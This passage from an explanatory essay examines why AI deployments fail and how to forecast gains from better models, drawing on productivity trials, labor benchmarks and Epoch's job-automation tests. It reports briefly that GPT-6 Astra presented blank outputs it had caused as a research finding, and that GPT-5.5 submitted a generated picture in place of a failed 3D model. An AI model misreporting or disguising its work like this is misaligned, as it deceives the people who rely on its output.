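The answers would matter most to the dispute over AI's role. If reviewers spent an hour on the target and studied old images, the case for blaming the records is stronger. If they approved it in seconds because Maven displayed it as ready to strike, automation bias and the pace of targeting were major causes too. The report could not show for certain what would have happened in a slower campaign. President Trump has said he doubts that any report can be conclusive.

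Even a complete account of one strike would not show how often such errors happen. Cooper said in May that he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions, while the monitoring group Airwars has recorded hundreds of civilian casualty incidents in Iran since the war began. The Pentagon could estimate the error rate by randomly sampling the fixed sites it struck on the first day and checking what each building was being used for.

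## What past failures say about more capable systems

Better models have since replaced most of the ones involved in the failures described so far. Whether an upgrade would have prevented a failure depends on what caused it.

### What an upgrade removes

A more capable model removes many model limits, as Epic's second sepsis model did. It removes an information limit only if it can find the missing facts. A chatbot can ask a patient about a symptom, and targeting software can look up a building, but some facts are permanently lost because nobody recorded them.

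Unpredictability stays the same however good the model is, and so does friction, except where the system can do the organization's work itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can fill in online forms and update customer records. Outdated records contributed to several failures, including the strike on the school in Minab, so this ability could matter a great deal. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the model scored 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half as long. It still makes enough errors that someone should check the records it changes.

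Other friction comes from needing permission or staff. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two AI projects in a large national school system. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs so that schools can refer those who may need help. The team collected data and built an early model in two months. Extending the data collection to more schools took more than six additional months because the team had to negotiate approval and access site by site. A model that took no time to build would have saved at most the first two months.

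The other project analyzes recordings of children reading aloud to find early signs of learning difficulties. Before a wider rollout, reviewers wanted consent rules, limits on who could see the scores, and a formal route for referring children to qualified staff. An AI system could draft the consent form, but the project would still need qualified staff to take the referrals.

Legara and colleagues conclude that both projects stalled for institutional reasons. However, they also say the photograph project still needs more representative data, so nobody yet knows whether its model works for the whole country, and the institutional problems may be obscuring a technical limit.

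### A forecast with invented numbers

Suppose an analyst has sorted ten failed deployments by main cause and wants to know how many would succeed with the next model. For each kind of failure, the analyst estimates the chance that the next model would remove it.

| Cause | Failures | Chance of removal | Expected number removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model limit | 3 | 80% | 2.4 |
| Information limit | 2 | 20% | 0.4 |
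| Unpredictability | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Institutional friction | 4 | 10% | 0.4 |
| Total | 10 | | 3.2 |

The upgrade should remove 32% of the failures. A second analyst, who treats all six technical failures as model limits, expects it to remove 4.8 of them and 0.4 of the friction failures, or 52% of all failures. The analysts agree on how many failures were technical and how good the new model is, so the 20-percentage-point difference comes entirely from how they classify three cases.

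The forecast is also sensitive to the share of friction failures the new model could remove. The total would rise from 32% to 48% if the model could remove half of them by doing the organization's work, and fall to 28% if it could remove none.

Mixed causes can lower the estimate considerably. Suppose two of the three model-limit failures also involved friction bad enough to make the project fail by itself. The upgrade would have to remove both causes, which has a probability of 80% × 10%, or 8%, if they are independent. The expected total then falls to about 18%.

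### The case for slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known argument that friction will persist. They mean the title as a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and advice on how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant.

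*AI as Normal Technology* divides the spread of a technology into three stages. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates them with law firms. A new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many firms adopt the tool. A laboratory can release several models in a year, but a law firm has to decide who is liable for mistakes and how to train its junior lawyers. In slides with the same title, Narayanan adds that there is a big gap between models and products, and that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product is useful.

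Electrification is the standard historical example. The economic historian Paul David notes in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened. Their share took about two more decades to reach half.

Many factories at first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The large gains came later, when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and use lighter, single-story buildings. But an owner whose old factory still made money had little reason to rebuild it.

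*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) describes a similar delay in economic statistics. Suppose a firm with 100 employees makes 100 units a week. It assigns ten employees to reorganize the work around a new technology, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10%, because statisticians count all 100 employees but not the new way of working that ten of them are building. After the reorganization, the same 100 employees make 120 units. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

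The J-curve, in which costs come before gains, plausibly explains early disappointment, but people can use it to excuse almost any result. A technology that will never raise productivity also begins with costs and no gains. Anyone who uses the J-curve to defend a forecast should say when productivity will rise and which firms will show it first.

### The case that agents will work around friction

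Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the opposite in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI companies to build a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company much as a new employee does, with its own computer and access to documents and colleagues. Companies have to reorganize their work to get value from weaker models, but they could use a drop-in worker without doing so. He therefore thought that many companies might still be installing older tools when the drop-in worker arrived, and that the economic effect could come as a sudden jump.

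*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes AI companies using their own agents to speed up AI research. This produces better agents, which outperform the best human programmers by 2027. An AI company faces few of the obstacles that slow a hospital's adoption of AI, because it knows the product, owns the data and can change its procedures in a day. If the scenario is right, slow adoption elsewhere would do little to slow the improvement of the models.

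The comparison with electricity is imperfect because an electric motor could not redesign a factory. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) makes a related point about calculators, which took over the work of people who did sums for a living but could not do the jobs those people took next. An AI system that could do all of today's remote work would probably have general skills and could learn new jobs as they appeared, including some that involve reorganizing companies to use AI.

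Making an AI system more capable does not give it the authority to do a job. An agent can write an agreement for sharing pupils' health data, but only a legally authorized official can sign it. Competition could get around some of this friction, since a new company can build its procedures around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. Public school systems and armies face less of this competition, so friction should last longer there than in software or advertising.

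In the forecast above, Narayanan and Kapoor would keep the chance of removing friction near 10%, and Aschenbrenner would raise it sharply once agents pass a certain level of ability. Neither position depends on whether models are improving.

### Programmers with and without AI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran one of the few randomized trials of AI on people's real work (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

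The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. They knew the software extremely well and spent time checking and correcting suggestions that often fell short of their projects' standards. This points mainly to a limit of the model, though developers with more practice using AI might have wasted less time.

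*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports METR's repeat of the experiment with tools from late 2025. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less time, and their interval also included zero.

For the returning developers, this resembles a substitution test, since the same people did similar work with better models, though they had also had more practice. A new problem was that some developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it, probably the ones where AI helped most. METR therefore considered its new estimates unreliable and thought the true speedup was probably larger.

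In the first trial, the AI tools of early 2025 slowed down the expert developers who used them, but that result was probably out of date within a year. A forecaster who read only that trial would have concluded that AI slows down experts in general.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring model limits alone. It contains 240 projects that freelancers completed, including architectural plans, animations, games and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and the input files the freelancer had. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

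A person finished every project with the same inputs the AI had, so missing information rarely explains the AI's failures. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that required teamwork or contact with the client, so the failures didn't come from problems with colleagues or approvals. Almost all of them are therefore limits of the model or of the agent software that runs it.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Evaluators found that 46% of the AI systems' work was of poor quality, 36% was incomplete and 18% had corrupted files, with some work having more than one of these problems. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

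By July 2026 the best result had risen to 15.8%, or about 38 projects, with Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The agents' setup and budget had changed along with the model. The newer agents worked in a virtual computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticized each draft as a demanding client would. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original spending limit as $30 per project, while the limit for Fable 5 was $150.

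A cleaner comparison is between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model that used the same agent software in the same round of tests. Opus 4.8 succeeded on 8.3% of the projects, compared with 15.8% for Fable 5. Its spending limit was lower, at $50, but the testers set the limits so that few projects would reach them. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the difference between the models.

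In the same results, successes rose more than sixfold, from about six to 38, but failures fell only 14%, from 234 to 202. If the earlier forecast used 14% instead of 80% as the chance of removing a model limit, the upgrade would remove about 12% of all ten failures instead of 32%. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for fielded systems, because organizations usually choose tasks they think AI can nearly do, and nobody chose these projects for that reason.

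### Work at a research organization

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. Each of six models received about the same background information as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task, without human help.

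*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. The models did best at well-defined work such as coding. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the blank answers as an important finding about those models' abilities.

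In November, Epoch tested six models again, this time including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general capability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees.

When an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job in February, AI failed every task. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. Removing tasks that a model can do keeps the average score down, so forecasters should look at individual tasks as well as the average.

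A score of 65% can have little practical value, but that could change quickly. To see why, suppose a task has ten criteria, the work must meet all of them, and the model's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real criteria are not independent, and a person can repair a draft that fails one or two. But the table shows how a model can improve for a long time without finishing any more tasks, and then finish many more after a small improvement.

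### When one stage gets faster

A model can also succeed at its own task and leave the final result almost unchanged. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Such estimates deserve caution, especially in a study by a company that sells AI, because the developers in METR's study believed AI had saved them time when it had not.

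About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

Suppose a laboratory comes up with ten hypotheses a month and can test four. If AI doubles that to 20, the laboratory still tests four, and its backlog grows by 16 a month instead of six. AI might help it learn more by choosing four better hypotheses to test. Otherwise, it will learn more only if it can run more tests, which may require more equipment, technicians or patients. Someone who judged the model by the laboratory's published results might conclude that it had failed.

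### The predictions at the end of 2026

In at least one respect, *AI 2027* did not overestimate AI capabilities. It described the agents of early 2026 as bad at long tasks, such as winning video games they had never played. Mantell and Stewart report that by October, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its attempts at the hardest difficulty of Slay the Spire 2, a strategy game released this year. Top human players win about 95%. The scenario's most important events take place in 2027, so it is too early to judge them.

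Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker has not arrived. Epoch came close to testing one by giving each model a new employee's information and accounts, and none was good enough. *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes another test, in which agents had to handle changing duties and follow an organization's rules for nine simulated hours. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. If each day's outcome were independent of the others, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a workweek about 16% of the time.

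New employees improve with practice, but in July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that models learned from experience when they played the same board game repeatedly.

The gap between AI systems and human experts is closing. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers the model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. He says its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. He also points out that computer work is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

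Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow adoption fits 2026 reasonably well. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* cites polling in which people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task. In McKinsey's survey, most respondents did not credit AI with any increase in earnings.

However, Hong and colleagues offer another explanation for the small economic effect, which is that AI's work is not yet good enough. A company that declines to hand over a task because the AI does it badly is responding sensibly to a model limit. If most companies are in that position, adoption could speed up as soon as models are good enough, and the slow adoption of 2026 would be weak evidence of friction.

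The evidence from 2026 therefore cannot settle the argument, because models still fall short on many tasks. A better test would measure how long organizations take to hand over only those tasks that AI already does to an employee's standard. Epoch began to automate its charts within months, but its staff study AI for a living. The school system in Legara and colleagues' study took more than half a year just to gain access to more classrooms. Most employers probably fall between the two.

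### Choosing past cases to learn from

Forecasters often start with a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to suggest how often the next one will succeed. Failure rates from surveys of "AI projects" are a poor basis for a forecast because they mix many kinds of work. A better reference class for a new sepsis alarm would be other hospital alarms for rare conditions, including those that worked.

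Benchmarks can mislead in the same way. In late 2025, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI found that the best models were approaching the quality of experts' work on GDPval, a set of professional tasks. At about the same time, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects, succeeded on only 2.5% of them. GDPval's tasks are mostly shorter and self-contained, while the freelance projects involve many kinds of files and more complicated work. GDPval is therefore more useful for forecasting how well AI will draft a memo, and the Remote Labor Index for forecasting whether it can replace an architect's assistant.

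How long a task takes a person doesn't always predict how hard it is for a model. Models tend to do worse on coding tasks that take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline across the freelance projects it studied. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they still can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

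### Separating capability from adoption

A forecast that AI will "transform" hospitals by some date combines at least two predictions. It is clearer to estimate the chance that a system will be good enough, and then the chance that hospitals will use it properly if it is:

P(benefit) = P(good enough) × P(used properly, if good enough)

If a model has a 70% chance of working well enough, and the hospital then has a 40% chance of using it well, the chance of a benefit is 28%. A better model might raise the first figure to 90%, which would raise the chance of a benefit to 36%. Raising the second figure by the same 20 points instead would raise it to 42%. But a better model would be a reason to change the second figure only if it made the system easier to use or did some of the hospital's work. In the United States, for example, wrongful arrests involving face recognition continued while the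 algorithms became much more accurate.

Tests on real work, such as Epoch's, help show whether a system is good enough. To predict adoption, a forecaster can look at how long the organization took to approve and install its last few systems, when its contracts expire, and whether anyone has time to act on the results.

### Learning from a second attempt

When an organization retries a failed system with a better model, the result is evidence about the original cause. Suppose an analyst thinks a model limit and friction were equally likely causes of a failure. As in the earlier forecast, an upgrade removes a model limit 80% of the time and friction 10% of the time.

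If the second attempt also fails, the chance that the cause was a model limit falls from 50% to 18%:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.18

If the second attempt succeeds, that chance rises to 89%:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89

These figures assume that the organization stayed the same and that the new model was substantially better at this task. If the upgrade was minor, another failure is little evidence of friction. On a task as hard as the freelance projects, where upgrades removed only 14% of the failures, a failed second attempt would barely change the chance of a model limit, leaving it at 49%.

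Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposes giving AI the same real work tasks at regular intervals to see how much it has improved. A hospital or police force could do the same with cases from its own failed project. It would then know when the model had become good enough, instead of guessing from general benchmarks, and could start on the slower organizational changes before then.

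### Allowing for new failures

An upgrade that removes old failures can introduce new ones. If the new system in the earlier forecast also caused two failures that the old one would not have, the net improvement would fall from 32% to 12%.

Some new failures are harder to notice because the work looks better. For one freelance project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. Its 3D model was crude and misshapen, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator and submitted that instead. A client who looked only at the picture would not have noticed the problem until a builder needed the model.

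Checks designed around old failures may miss new kinds of failure. An AI judge built for the index was adjusted until its overall acceptance rate for earlier models matched that of human evaluators. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. If a company had relied on this judge, at least 65% of the work it accepted would have been below a professional standard. The judge did rank the models correctly, so it could still help a company choose between them.

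Autonomy also increases the number of mistakes that reach the outside world. Suppose an assistant drafts 100 letters a week, 5% contain a serious mistake, and an employee catches nine in ten of those before sending. On average, one bad letter goes out every two weeks. The company then buys a better agent, which makes serious mistakes in only 0.5% of letters, a tenth of the old rate, and lets it send 1,000 a week without review. On average, five bad letters now go out every week, ten times as many as before.

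The company may still be better off, because it also sends 995 good letters, but that depends on how much harm a mistake does. Five wrong appointment times a week may be tolerable, but five wrong drug doses would not be. A forecast of harm therefore has to include how many actions the system will take, how many of them a person will review, and how bad the worst ones could be.
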